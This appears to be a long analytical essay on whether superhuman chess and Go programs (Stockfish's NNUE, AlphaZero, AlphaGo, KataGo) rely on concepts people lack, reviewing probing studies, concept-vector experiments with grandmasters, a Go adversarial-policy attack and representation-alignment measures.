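Yu Nasu introduced the efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE, in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Volunteers adapted it to chess, and it entered Stockfish's main code on August 6, 2020. Its inputs are yes-or-no entries that record where pieces stand in relation to a king, and none of them measure king safety or mobility. For example, one entry is 1 if Black's king is on g8 and a particular piece is on d8, and 0 otherwise. A typical move changes only a few entries, so the engine can update part of the network's calculation and reuse the rest.

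Maharaj and colleagues report that the NNUE network was about half as fast as the handcrafted evaluation. Speed mattered enough that, on the day NNUE arrived, a developer proposed using it only where material was fairly balanced (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946*, 2020).

The network more than made up for its slowness. In 60,000 very fast games reported by the Stockfish project, the version with NNUE won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, scoring about 63% of the points, a lead of 93 Elo. In another 40,000 games with more time and more processors, the lead was 89 Elo. Pálsson and Björnsson put the immediate gain at 80 Elo, while a news report, *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, gave a gain of more than 100 within a month.

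The gap then grew, and the handcrafted evaluation was about 250 Elo weaker by the time the developers removed it, according to Stockfish's documentation as quoted in a Lichess forum post. An engine with that lead would be expected to score about 81 points in every 100 games.

Some of that growth may be due to neglect. According to Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, the notes on the change that deleted the old evaluation, the developers had kept it "in frozen form" since 2020. For three years, they improved the networks and left the human terms alone. They probably also adjusted the search to suit the network, which would have put the old evaluation at a further disadvantage. The gap would presumably be smaller if they had spent the same effort on the human terms, though nobody has measured by how much.

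Stockfish remained very strong with only its handcrafted evaluation. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a tester who had removed the network from Stockfish 16 estimated that the resulting engine was 30 to 40 Elo stronger than the last version before NNUE, and still among the best 14 or 15 engines. This is one person's estimate from fast games, but it suggests that better search kept making the engine stronger while its concepts stayed the same.

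Deleting Stockfish's human-written evaluation in 2023 weakened the engine by only about 2 Elo (1.7 to 2.4 in three tests of 100,000 games each), although that code had made up a quarter of the program. By then Stockfish used it only when one side was far ahead in material, because it was faster than the network and accuracy mattered less there. The tests therefore measure its value in that narrow role, not the value of human concepts in general. According to the notes, the developers had also hoped to get ideas for new network inputs from the old code, but this never happened.

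Some familiar ideas have since returned as inputs to the network. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without the handcrafted evaluation, which had included threats among its 13 terms. In January 2026, Stockfish 18 gave the network new inputs that mark which pieces are under threat. The network could in principle have worked this out from the positions of the pieces, so the new inputs added no information about the board, but they left the network less to compute. Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns.

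Stockfish 17, 18 and 19 each gained up to about 45 Elo on the previous major release. Tang and colleagues rate Stockfish 18 at 3692 and the first Stockfish at 2747, so the older program would expect less than half a point from 100 games against the newer one. The Stockfish project says that the engine is stronger than any human even on old hardware, and that it can examine over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), a volunteer group's ratings of engines, puts Stockfish 18 eight points behind the engine Reckless at Fischer Random, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces, but the difference is within the margin of error.

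### The price of human concepts in search

An Elo gap at equal time doesn't show whether an engine with human concepts could catch up by searching more. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) answer this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, although they were studying something else. They needed versions of Stockfish 15.1 that matched the strength of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, with Leela examining 400 positions per move. They varied the number of positions Stockfish could examine, playing at least 1,000 games against Leela at each setting, until the two scored about equally.

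| Engine and evaluation | Positions examined per move |
|---|---|
| Leela | 400 |
| Stockfish with NNUE | about 81,000 |
| Stockfish with the handcrafted evaluation | about 4,100,000 |

The handcrafted version needed about 50 times as many positions as the NNUE version. It could search them about twice as fast, so it would need roughly 25 times as long per move. The ratio of 50 uses the paper's figure of 4.1 million positions for the handcrafted version. The paper later gives 1.4 million, which would make the ratio about 17, but 4.1 million is more likely to be right because it appears twice, once as the result of the matching and once to explain why the experiments needed so much computation.

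An engine with human-written evaluation terms needs more search because those terms miss things that a network detects at once, and the engine has to find them by searching ahead. The extra search is large but feasible. Fluri and colleagues chose 400 positions because Leela already plays at a superhuman level with that many, so Stockfish reached that level too when it matched Leela using human-written terms. Searching the 4.1 million positions it needed would take less than a hundredth of a second at the top speed that Stockfish 18 reaches with its network.

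For Leela, the ratio of positions searched is not the ratio of computation, because one evaluation by its large network takes far more arithmetic than one of Stockfish's. The matching also covers only one level of strength. At higher levels, extra search may help less, and the handcrafted version would then need more than 50 times as many positions to keep up.

The same experiments also suggest that search can compensate for a flawed evaluation. Fluri and colleagues scored positions before and after exchanging the two sides' pieces, which cannot change who is winning. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the score shifted by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of positions with NNUE but in only 1.4% with the handcrafted evaluation. The human-written terms were not more reliable in themselves, since the rate of large shifts rose to 4.5% when the researchers cut the handcrafted version's search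 to 81,000 positions per move.

A better evaluation can also direct the search away from the answer. Maharaj and colleagues tested Stockfish 14, which uses NNUE, and Leela on Plaskett's puzzle, which stumped several grandmasters at a tournament in 1987 before the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White appears to be losing but can force checkmate in 15 moves, giving up material along the way. Leela examined 60 million positions without finding the first move, because its network favored another move and 92.5% of its search went there. Stockfish found the checkmate in about 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. Given the first move, Leela needed 5.5 million positions to find the rest and Stockfish about 500 million, so Leela's strong learned evaluation saved a great deal of search once it started from the right move.

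### Learned evaluation as stored search

The network could have its lead without using distinctions people lack, because it learned from the results of Stockfish's own searches. The first NNUE networks trained on millions of positions, each with the score Stockfish gave it after a search of moderate depth. According to Maharaj and colleagues, the network learned to predict what the handcrafted evaluation would return after such a search, and can be thought of as a "search depth multiplier". If the network predicts the result of a search eight half-moves deep, an engine that searches 20 half-moves and then consults it gets something like the result of a search of 28.

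Suppose a knight is one jump away from a fork, an attack on the enemy king and queen at once. Material is equal, so a simple sum of the pieces scores the position as level. A search of three half-moves finds the jump, the king's escape and the capture of the queen, and returns a much higher score. The network is trained on the position paired with that higher score. After enough examples, it gives a high score to similar arrangements of knight, king and queen without any search. It has learned the results of earlier searches, which follow entirely from the rules of chess and the human-written evaluation terms.

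Whether such a network has new concepts depends on what counts as a short definition. "The handcrafted score after a search of eight half-moves" is short and uses only terms familiar to chess programmers, so by description length alone, the function that the first network learned was not new. But applying that definition takes too much calculation for a person at the board.

A short definition makes a distinction familiar only if it is also quick enough to apply. "White can force a win from here" is a short sentence that any beginner understands, and together with the same sentence for Black it settles the true value of every position. If a short definition were enough, no distinction about who is winning at chess could be new. Because speed also matters, the network's shortcuts could be new concepts even though the scores it imitates are not.

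People who think speed is enough can attribute the network's lead to the searching the computer did during training, since it now draws on the results. Their opponents reply that the network could not have stored those results one by one. It has to score positions that never occurred in training, so it must have learned regularities on the board that predict what a search will return, and those regularities are the distinctions in question. The regularities do exist, but that doesn't show that people lack them, since one of them is the fork, which every club player knows by name.

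Stored search explains the first gain of 80 to 100 Elo better than the rest of the lead, because the training scores for that gain came from the old human-written terms. The link to those terms has since weakened. The Lichess forum post quotes a description of Stockfish's data generator, which plays games against itself and records the evaluations, so a version with a network can produce training scores for its successors. Stockfish 18 trained on over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, and Stockfish 19 on hundreds of billions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. Like AlphaZero, Leela learns from the results of its own games and from its own searches, without human-written terms.

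The stored search in the current networks is therefore search over the rules of chess, with no list of human concepts underneath. Leela also influenced Stockfish before the old code was removed. When Pálsson and Björnsson studied Stockfish 14.1, the project's list of good training data already included a set of positions generated by Leela. Stored search over the old terms therefore cannot explain all of the gap's later growth to 250 Elo. Some of it could come from distinctions that entered through Leela, some from better training, and some from neglect of the handcrafted evaluation.

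### Where the two evaluations disagree

Pálsson and Björnsson scored 100,000 of the positions from Leela with both evaluations, without search. The two largely agreed with each other and with chess books on what the pieces are worth. But the weighted sum of the 13 old terms that came closest to the network's scores explained less than half of their variation.

They also estimated how much each term helps explain each evaluation by averaging its contribution over many combinations with the other terms. These are the six largest contributions.

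| Term | Share of handcrafted evaluation | Share of NNUE evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 |

The shares for all 13 terms add up to 1 for the handcrafted evaluation, because the terms define it. For the network they add up to about 0.75. Such shares normally sum to the total variation explained, so the table implies about three quarters, but the figure in the text is under a half. The paper does not resolve the discrepancy. On either figure, a weighted sum of the old terms leaves a substantial part of the variation in the network's evaluation unexplained.

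That remainder need not consist of new concepts. A weighted sum cannot capture the effect of a term that matters only in combination with another. The comparison also uses both evaluations without search, although the network learned from scores that included search, so anything it learned from search will show up as disagreement. A better test would compare the network's immediate score with the handcrafted score after a search of, say, ten half-moves. If agreement rose sharply, most of the remainder would be the learned results of searching with familiar terms. The remaining disagreement would be the place to look for new distinctions.

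The researchers examined by hand positions where the two evaluations gave a clear advantage to opposite sides. The network was usually better at judging threats that take several moves to carry out, such as forks, attacks that lead to checkmate and pawns about to promote. The human-written evaluation would have needed search to detect these threats, so this is the result we would expect if the network had stored what search finds. The examples all have familiar names.

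King safety is a more promising candidate. The old formula for it accounts for little of the network's output, yet the network evaluates attacks on the king well, and the researchers conclude that it has "seemingly" found a better method. They found, for example, that the old formula often overrates the danger when a rook or queen can attack the king immediately. Strong players would presumably make this mistake less often, so part of what the network learned about king safety may be something good players already recognise but programmers never managed to write down.

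Klein retells an anecdote about the engine Shredder that shows how this can happen. Shredder's programmer, Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, asked a strong player what was wrong with one of the engine's moves so that he could correct the program. The player could tell that the move was bad but could not give a rule, and answered only that "you just don't play like that". Chess players' vocabulary includes distinctions that experts can point to but not state as rules, and a handcrafted evaluation leaves most of those out. The 250 Elo gap therefore measures what is missing from written-down chess knowledge, and it overstates what chess players themselves lack.

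Pálsson and Björnsson also trained probes to estimate the old concepts from the network's internal values. The probes recovered every concept better after the first hidden layer than from the raw inputs, and the one for *winnable* did more than four times as well. The network thus made the familiar concepts easier to read off the board, even though its final scores combine them differently. The probes did worst with concepts such as king safety and threats, where the hand inspection also showed the largest differences.

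### A draw that the network missed

In one well-known ending, the human-written evaluation terms were better than the network. An attacker with a bishop and a pawn against a bare king normally wins easily. The exception is a rook's pawn (a pawn on the edge of the board) whose promotion square is the colour the bishop cannot reach. If the defending king gets to that corner, the attacker cannot drive it out, and the game is a draw. Players call this the wrong rook's pawn, or the wrong bishop.

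According to Next Chess Move's *Use classical eval for Bishop vs Pawns*, a developer found that NNUE was "incapable of recognizing" these draws. Stockfish could therefore turn a winning position into a draw by exchanging pieces. The developers fixed this by returning to the handcrafted evaluation whenever one side had a bishop and pawns against pawns alone. They tested for a gain in strength with games that began from endgame positions. In the longer of two runs, the new version won 29,799 of 159,056 games and lost 29,378, a gain of about one Elo. They also checked that the change did not weaken Stockfish in games from their usual starting positions.

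The rule fits in two sentences, and applying it requires only the squares of the kings, the bishop and the pawns, which were all in the network's inputs. The old evaluation handled the ending, so the scores that the first networks learned from should have reflected it. The most likely causes of the failure are that such endings were rare in the training positions or that the network was too small to learn an exception that affects so few games. A learned evaluation can therefore be far stronger overall and still miss a distinction that most club players know.

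By 2023, Stockfish used the old terms only in positions where the material balance was nearly decisive, so later networks or better search had apparently made this fix unnecessary. The underlying difficulty, evaluating fortresses, lasted longer. A fortress is a position in which the weaker side cannot make progress but cannot be beaten either, and the wrong rook's pawn is a simple example. More than five years after NNUE arrived, Stockfish's developers still listed better evaluation of fortresses among the improvements in Stockfish 18, and they credited it to changes in the search.

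## Whether expert players can learn what AlphaZero and AlphaGo knew

Stockfish's first networks learned from scores produced partly by human-written terms, so people unsurprisingly recognise much of what they do. AlphaZero learned only from games against itself. Any concept it shares with human players is therefore one that both found in the game, and anything it learned that they don't know may be a new concept. Researchers have looked for both shared and new concepts, and have asked some of the world's best players to learn what AlphaZero found.

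### Which human concepts AlphaZero arrived at

McGrath and colleagues used 100,000 positions from human games to train probes on every layer of AlphaZero's network, at many points in a training run of a million steps. They scored the probes on 30,000 other positions using r², which is 1 when a probe predicts a concept perfectly and 0 when it does no better than always guessing the concept's average value.

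The probes could recover little before roughly 32,000 training steps, and then their accuracy rose quickly for many concepts at about the same time. In the trained network, accuracy typically climbed over the first ten blocks and then levelled off. By 64,000 steps, a probe on the tenth block could predict Stockfish 8's overall score for a position with an r² above 0.75, according to the preprint by McGrath and colleagues. Other probes could tell whether a player was in check, could capture the enemy queen, or faced checkmate on the next move. Recognising a threat of checkmate requires looking a move ahead, so the network had learned a little of what search provides.

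Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, were hard to recover. This may be because the researchers restricted the probes to a small number of the network's values. Information about pawns is spread across the board, so a probe that uses only a few values will miss some of it.

Without seeing the probe results, former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared versions of AlphaZero from 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps by looking at games between them. The first version's estimates of what pieces are worth were crude, and the second's were solid. The third was better at judging king safety, and the fourth was much better at judging which attacks would succeed. Kramnik could describe these changes in terms any strong player would use, and their order matches the one the probes found.

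### How far those concepts explain its evaluation

The r² of 0.75 measures how well AlphaZero's network predicts Stockfish's evaluation. The room left for new concepts depends instead on how well human concepts predict AlphaZero's evaluation, which McGrath and colleagues also examined. When they predicted it from the difference in pieces alone, the implied piece values ended up close to the ones beginners learn. The finding that material matters early in training and king safety late comes from a similar prediction based on six of Stockfish's broader concepts. One of the six, imbalance, ended up with almost no weight.

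The main text gives these weights but not how accurate the predictions were, so readers can't tell from it how much of AlphaZero's evaluation the six concepts leave unexplained. Any new concept would have to be in that unexplained part.

Some evidence suggests that this remainder is substantial. As AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's scores for threats and material became harder to recover from the network's last layers. The network may use these concepts to compute something else and then discard them, or it may store them in a form that can't be recovered with a weighted sum. The researchers also split the network's activity into recurring patterns without using any list of concepts, and could not explain most of those in the later layers. They concluded that their tests for human concepts mainly examine the earlier layers.

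AlphaZero also didn't always learn the same thing. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black has two main replies that many experts now consider equally good. Of four training runs with the same design and rules, two ended with a preference of about 90% for one reply and two with a similar preference for the other. This is only a small difference between good moves, but it supports the idea that a system that learns from its own games can settle into one of several successful ways to play.

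### Turning lines of play into concepts

Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts without starting from a list of human ones. They took two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo and kept only positions from AlphaZero's games where the two chose different best moves. Anything that only the stronger version had learned should matter in these positions.

In each position, AlphaZero searches possible continuations and prefers one of them. The researchers compared the preferred line with lines the search had rejected, keeping only pairs in which AlphaZero rated one clearly higher. They then looked for a list of weights, called a concept vector, that makes the weighted sum of the network's internal values higher at each step of the preferred line than at the matching step of a rejected one. If several lists work, the method picks the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which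 usually leaves most of them at zero.

Suppose a layer had only three values. Along the preferred line they are 6, 5, 1 and then 3, 6, 4. Along the rejected line they are 2, 3, 4 and then 5, 4, 1. Only the middle value is higher on the preferred line than on the rejected line at both steps, so the vector puts all its weight there, and whatever that value measures is the candidate concept. As printed, the inequalities would also hold for a vector of zeros, so the calculation presumably requires a minimum margin. The method can also look for something the preferred line avoids, such as the loss of a piece.

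To check the method, the researchers applied it to concepts that people had already labelled. The vectors they found correctly ordered about 92% of new examples for puzzle sets on strategic themes, such as occupying a vacant square, and about 76% for Stockfish's concepts. According to the preprint by Schut and colleagues, pushing the network's internal values in the direction of a vector also made AlphaZero better at the matching puzzles, which suggests that the network uses what the vectors capture.

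Unlabelled concepts leave much more room for error. A real layer has 16,384 values, and one position gives at most a few dozen inequalities, so some vector of weights will nearly always satisfy them, even if it describes nothing that occurs in any other position. The researchers therefore needed ways to discard most of the vectors.

### Can another network learn it?

First, a concept had to be teachable. For each vector, Schut and colleagues collected other positions in which the same weights favoured AlphaZero's preferred line, and used these as examples of the concept. The student was the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the examples. They trained the student on some of the examples and tested it on the rest.

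Students trained on examples of the concept improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and quickly reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. The filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

This is a good test of whether a vector captures something useful, but a poor test of whether grandmasters already know it. The published learning curves are for a student that had trained for only 16,000 steps. If those steps are comparable with the steps in the earlier study, this is the version Kramnik said had a crude understanding of material. Such a student could learn much that any club player already knows.

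The curves also show, oddly, that students trained on examples of a concept improved more at random positions than students trained on random positions did. So the students learned at least some general chess skill from the examples.

### Is it missing from human games?

To find out whether AlphaZero's games contain anything that human games lack, the researchers fed 17,184 positions from each set of games into the network. For each layer, they calculated the rank of the resulting values, which is the number of independent directions they span. The rank would be 1 if every position produced a multiple of the same pattern. They used the rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

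| Part of the network | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (the board itself) | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games span about 5% more directions than human games in layer 19 of its network and about 3% more in layer 23, although the positions themselves are no more varied. The researchers therefore searched for concepts in those two layers.

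They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from directions found in human games, and again from the same number of directions found in AlphaZero's games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the teaching test. Out of every 10,000 candidates, about 240 would pass the teaching test and about 175 would pass both.

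The comparison measures how AlphaZero's network responds to positions from human games, not what players know, and they may know plenty that seldom comes up in those positions. The network trained on its own games, so it may make finer distinctions among the kinds of position it has seen most. The candidate vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, so we would expect them to be easier to rebuild from those games even if every one were familiar to people. A fairer check would extract vectors from grandmaster games in the same way and count how many pass as "novel". If many did, the filter would be weak evidence about human knowledge.

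### Four grandmasters and about a hundred answers

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four chess players. In their preprint, they thank Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave for taking part. All four have held a world championship title of some kind.

Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

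| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

These counts come from the paper Schut and colleagues published in 2025. The 2023 preprint reported 44% for the fourth grandmaster after the lesson, which is consistent with 7 correct out of 16. The journal version gives a new count but still prints the old gain of six points beside it. Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%).

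The improvement is probably not pure luck, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. If the scores that changed were equally likely to rise or fall, 8 or more of the 10 would rise about 5% of the time. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but given these rises and falls, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least about 0.3. The gain is therefore at most a little under three standard errors from zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported figures.

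It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed them to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. After seeing a dozen quiet moves that no one would expect, a player may start the next puzzle by looking for a quiet move they would normally dismiss. The researchers think this is less likely in players who look for such moves for a living. However, they describe no control group, such as grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's answers to puzzles about other concepts before taking the same final test. They made almost the same comparison for the networks and found that general improvement was part of the effect.

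Other flaws could have hidden some learning. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and with four per concept, one hard puzzle could change the score by 25 percentage points. The grandmasters also had limited time. In the final test, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which counted as wrong.

Agreement with AlphaZero isn't always the right measure either. In one endgame, AlphaZero chose a pawn move that forced a draw. The grandmaster pointed out that the position was drawn anyway, and that Black could keep playing without risk while White might go wrong. AlphaZero's choice was "practically definitely a wrong move". Schut and colleagues fairly describe the study as preliminary and a proof of concept.

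### The pawn on h6

One of the puzzles gives an example of a possible new concept. On the ninth move, White has to choose a square for a bishop. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural move that develops the piece and supports the centre. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which invites Black to chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then goes back to e3, and Black seems to have gained a free pawn move.

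The free move is harmful. In one line of AlphaZero's search, the two sides exchange knights and White's queen takes a pawn in the centre. Black moves a knight to g4, which uncovers an attack on the queen. White ignores the attack and takes the knight. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop that captured it. By the usual count, White has given up a queen worth nine points for a knight, a bishop and a pawn worth seven. But White continues developing pieces, and the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. White is better, but would be losing if that pawn were still on h7.

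Chess players have names for every part of this plan, including provoking a weakness, the queen sacrifice and the exposed king. Schut and colleagues agree that the general idea of provoking a weakness is not new, and say the novelty is in how the ideas work together here. A few sentences are enough to explain the plan, so it is a recombination of familiar ideas.

But the concept is supposed to be more general than the plan. In another puzzle the method assigned to the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move and later pushes the pawn in front of its own king, sacrificing it to open lines on that side. The researchers admit it is unclear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They loosely describe the concept as using the opponent's tactical weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive goals. In a graph of how concept vectors predict one another, it was connected to familiar ideas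 such as space and recapturing material.

This could be because AlphaZero recognises a real pattern that the researchers can't yet put into words, or because the vector groups positions that have little in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from none correct out of four to two out of four, which does little to show which explanation is right. A direct test would be to show players new positions and ask which ones belong with the examples. A player who had learned the concept should be able to tell, even without being able to define it.

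### Known ideas in a different order of importance

The researchers think AlphaZero's play is unusual mainly because it and people have different expectations about which concepts matter in a given position, rather than because it uses new concepts. Human players learn to control the centre, develop the pieces and bring the king to safety in the opening, and these rules narrow what they consider. AlphaZero wasn't taught these rules, so it can neglect the king or a lost pawn when space and active pieces are worth more, and it readily switches from one side of the board to the other.

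In one puzzle where most players would continue an attack on the king, AlphaZero moves its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues write in their preprint that this was the only way to keep an advantage. The grandmaster chose the attacking move, which by their own assessment only equalised.

AlphaZero also plays differently from people because it assumes a perfect opponent, gains nothing by winning quickly and can calculate far more. It will therefore enter complicated positions that a person would sensibly avoid. None of these differences requires a concept that people lack, and some aren't an advantage against human opponents.

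If that is the whole story, it mostly supports the view that better weighting and recombination are enough. But the weights would have to depend on the position. "Material matters less than you think" is bad advice in most games, and AlphaZero's evaluations reflect when material does matter less. Stating those conditions briefly would give chess players some better rules of thumb, but if the conditions needed thousands of exceptions, they would amount to a new concept built from old parts. Nobody has measured how long the rule would have to be.

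If the grandmasters really learned the concepts they were taught, the teaching experiment limits how much of those concepts they could have lacked beforehand. A chess position takes about 150 bits to specify, and each move in a line takes about five, so four examples of a concept with their solutions contain around a thousand bits, or about two lines of text. A person who can acquire a concept from so little must already have had most of it. On the strict definition used here, the concepts that the grandmasters picked up were therefore probably not new, but closer to unnamed ones. The study's filters also favoured this result, because they kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn from examples.

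Schut and colleagues would disagree with part of this argument. They write that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing concepts, because words are tied to existing ideas, and that a truly novel concept may need a new term. This is a reasonable warning against dismissing novelty too quickly. But it also means that no description, however short and familiar, would count as evidence against novelty, so the claim needs a test that does not depend on words. Two such tests are the length of the shortest adequate description and success at sorting new positions.

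### What happens in the deeper layers

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) also found human concepts fading with depth in another chess network, which has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could recover concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but with only 50 to 65% from its deeper layers, which they describe as drifting towards "alien" representations.

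The drop is real, but it isn't enough evidence to call the deeper layers' concepts "alien". The last layers of a chess network have to choose a move or score the position. Once the network has used the fact that White controls the centre to decide on a move, it doesn't need to keep that fact in an easily readable form. Low scores on a list of human concepts therefore can't show that the deeper layers contain unfamiliar ones. To show that, someone would have to find out what is in those layers.

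The same researchers built a test set of 240 positions from Fischer Random chess, where shuffled starting positions make memorised openings useless. Accuracy at recognising the concepts fell by 10 to 20%. Some of the apparent agreement with human concepts in ordinary chess may therefore come from familiar arrangements of pieces rather than from the general ideas. If so, the layers that seem to match human concepts match them less closely than the results from ordinary chess suggest.

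*Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines how Leela's preferences change from layer to layer by reading off the move each layer would choose if the network stopped there. Playing strength improved steadily with depth, but the ranking of moves kept changing into the late layers. Sometimes a middle layer had the correct solution to a puzzle and a later layer replaced it with a worse move. The final layers also gave more weight to safety and less to aggression.

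The difference between the layers seems to involve familiar concepts. In these puzzles, an earlier layer selects a brilliant attack, and a later layer wrongly replaces it with a move that keeps the king safer. Every player weighs attack against king safety, so this is evidence that the deepest layers reweigh known ideas, though they may also use unknown ones.

### Move 37 and move 78

AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, which Kim places among the things only machines know, has become the standard example of machine insight. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Shoulder hits are a common way to press down on a stone close to the edge, but conventional wisdom held that playing one as high as the fifth line gives the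 opponent too much territory underneath.

AlphaGo began its training by imitating human games, so it could estimate how a person would play. It put the chance of a person choosing this move at about one in 10,000, *Wired* reported in 2016. Its later training against itself and its search led it to play the move anyway.

Players therefore already had names for the move and for the objection to it. AlphaGo had found an exception to a rule of thumb. Hewitt and colleagues may be right that a general pattern lay behind the move, but a single move can't show whether AlphaGo relied on such a pattern or on a calculation that worked out well in one position. The odds of one in 10,000 mean only that a person was unlikely to play the move. In the fourth game, Lee's 78th move was one that AlphaGo had rated just as unlikely, and AlphaGo responded badly and lost. People can find moves that are rare in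 human play without help from a machine's concepts.

### Human play after AlphaGo

Go players learned from programs like AlphaGo mostly by studying their moves, without access to concept vectors. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*. They used a strong Go program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, comparing the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's choice. Professionals' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived.

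The professionals also departed from previously recorded play more often, and their new moves were more strongly associated with good decisions than before. The researchers suggest that the programs prompted people to abandon traditional strategies and explore new ones.

A well-known change of this kind is the early corner invasion. Teachers used to say that a player who places a stone beneath the opponent's lone corner stone gains a little territory but gives the opponent a strong wall facing the centre, which is worth more. AlphaGo's successors invaded corners early and often, and professionals now do so routinely. Territory and the influence of a wall are among the oldest concepts in Go, but the programs showed that players had overvalued the wall.

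Shin and colleagues' evidence has limits. A move can be new to the record without involving a new concept, and professionals may have improved partly by memorising the programs' most common openings. A historical comparison also can't rule out other changes in how professionals train. The study is still good evidence that people can learn part of what made these programs superhuman, and it covers far more play than the grandmaster study. It can't show how much people are unable to learn. The programs are still much stronger than the professionals, but speed of calculation alone could explain that.

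### A ring of stones

Superhuman programs can also lack skills that human amateurs have. KataGo is a free Go program that learns by self-play and is stronger than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program only to beat it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, but it played so badly that human amateurs could beat it.

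The attack relies on a rule that beginners learn in their first lesson. A connected group of stones stays on the board only while at least one empty point touches it, and a player captures the group by filling the last such point. The attacker lets KataGo surround some of its stones, so that KataGo's stones join up into a large ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside, and KataGo continues to play as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 out of 15 games without a computer's help.

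An amateur can see that the ring is in trouble by counting the empty points around it. KataGo's network evidently can't reliably recognize that such a ring is about to die, and its search doesn't correct the error in time. Strong players don't normally let such rings form, so the network probably saw few of them in its own games and learned little about them. The failure resembles the drawn bishop ending that Stockfish's network missed, because in both cases a program that outplays everyone lacks a familiar distinction that can be stated briefly.

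Training a Go program to make the missing distinction is harder than describing it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-constructed positions that show the attack, training repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing the network with one of a different design. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker trained specifically against it. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

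## Whether machine representations move toward human ones as performance rises

The game studies compared programs with people one concept or one move at a time. For image and language networks, researchers can compare whole representations across networks of widely varying accuracy, including a few that outperform people. If superhuman performance comes from familiar concepts, a network's representation should stay similar to the human one as its accuracy rises. If it requires new concepts, the similarity might grow until about human level and then shrink, as Olah's curve predicts.

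A network can match another network, people's behaviour (such as which objects they judge to be alike), or recordings of brain activity. Agreement among networks is not evidence that they agree with people. For example, two classifiers that both recognised horses by the photographer's watermark would match each other closely, even though people don't recognise horses that way.

### Comparing two tables of similarities

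Networks differ in how many values they compute, and the twelfth value in one has no counterpart in another. Researchers therefore compare how similar the same inputs are to one another within each network. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) calculate the similarity of two inputs by multiplying the matching values in their representations and adding up the products. They do this for every pair of inputs to make a table for each network, then measure the alignment of two networks by how similar their tables are.

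Suppose networks A and B give these similarities for four pictures, where 1 means identical:

| Pair | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Car and truck | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Dog and car | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Dog and truck | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Wolf and truck | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Wolf and car | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Both networks separate animals from vehicles, but they disagree about which animal is more like which vehicle. How similar the networks are depends on the measure:

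- Neighbour overlap lists the k most similar items to each item in each network, and takes the share that the two lists have in common. With k = 1, every picture has the same closest partner in both networks, so the score is 1. Guessing would give about 0.33.
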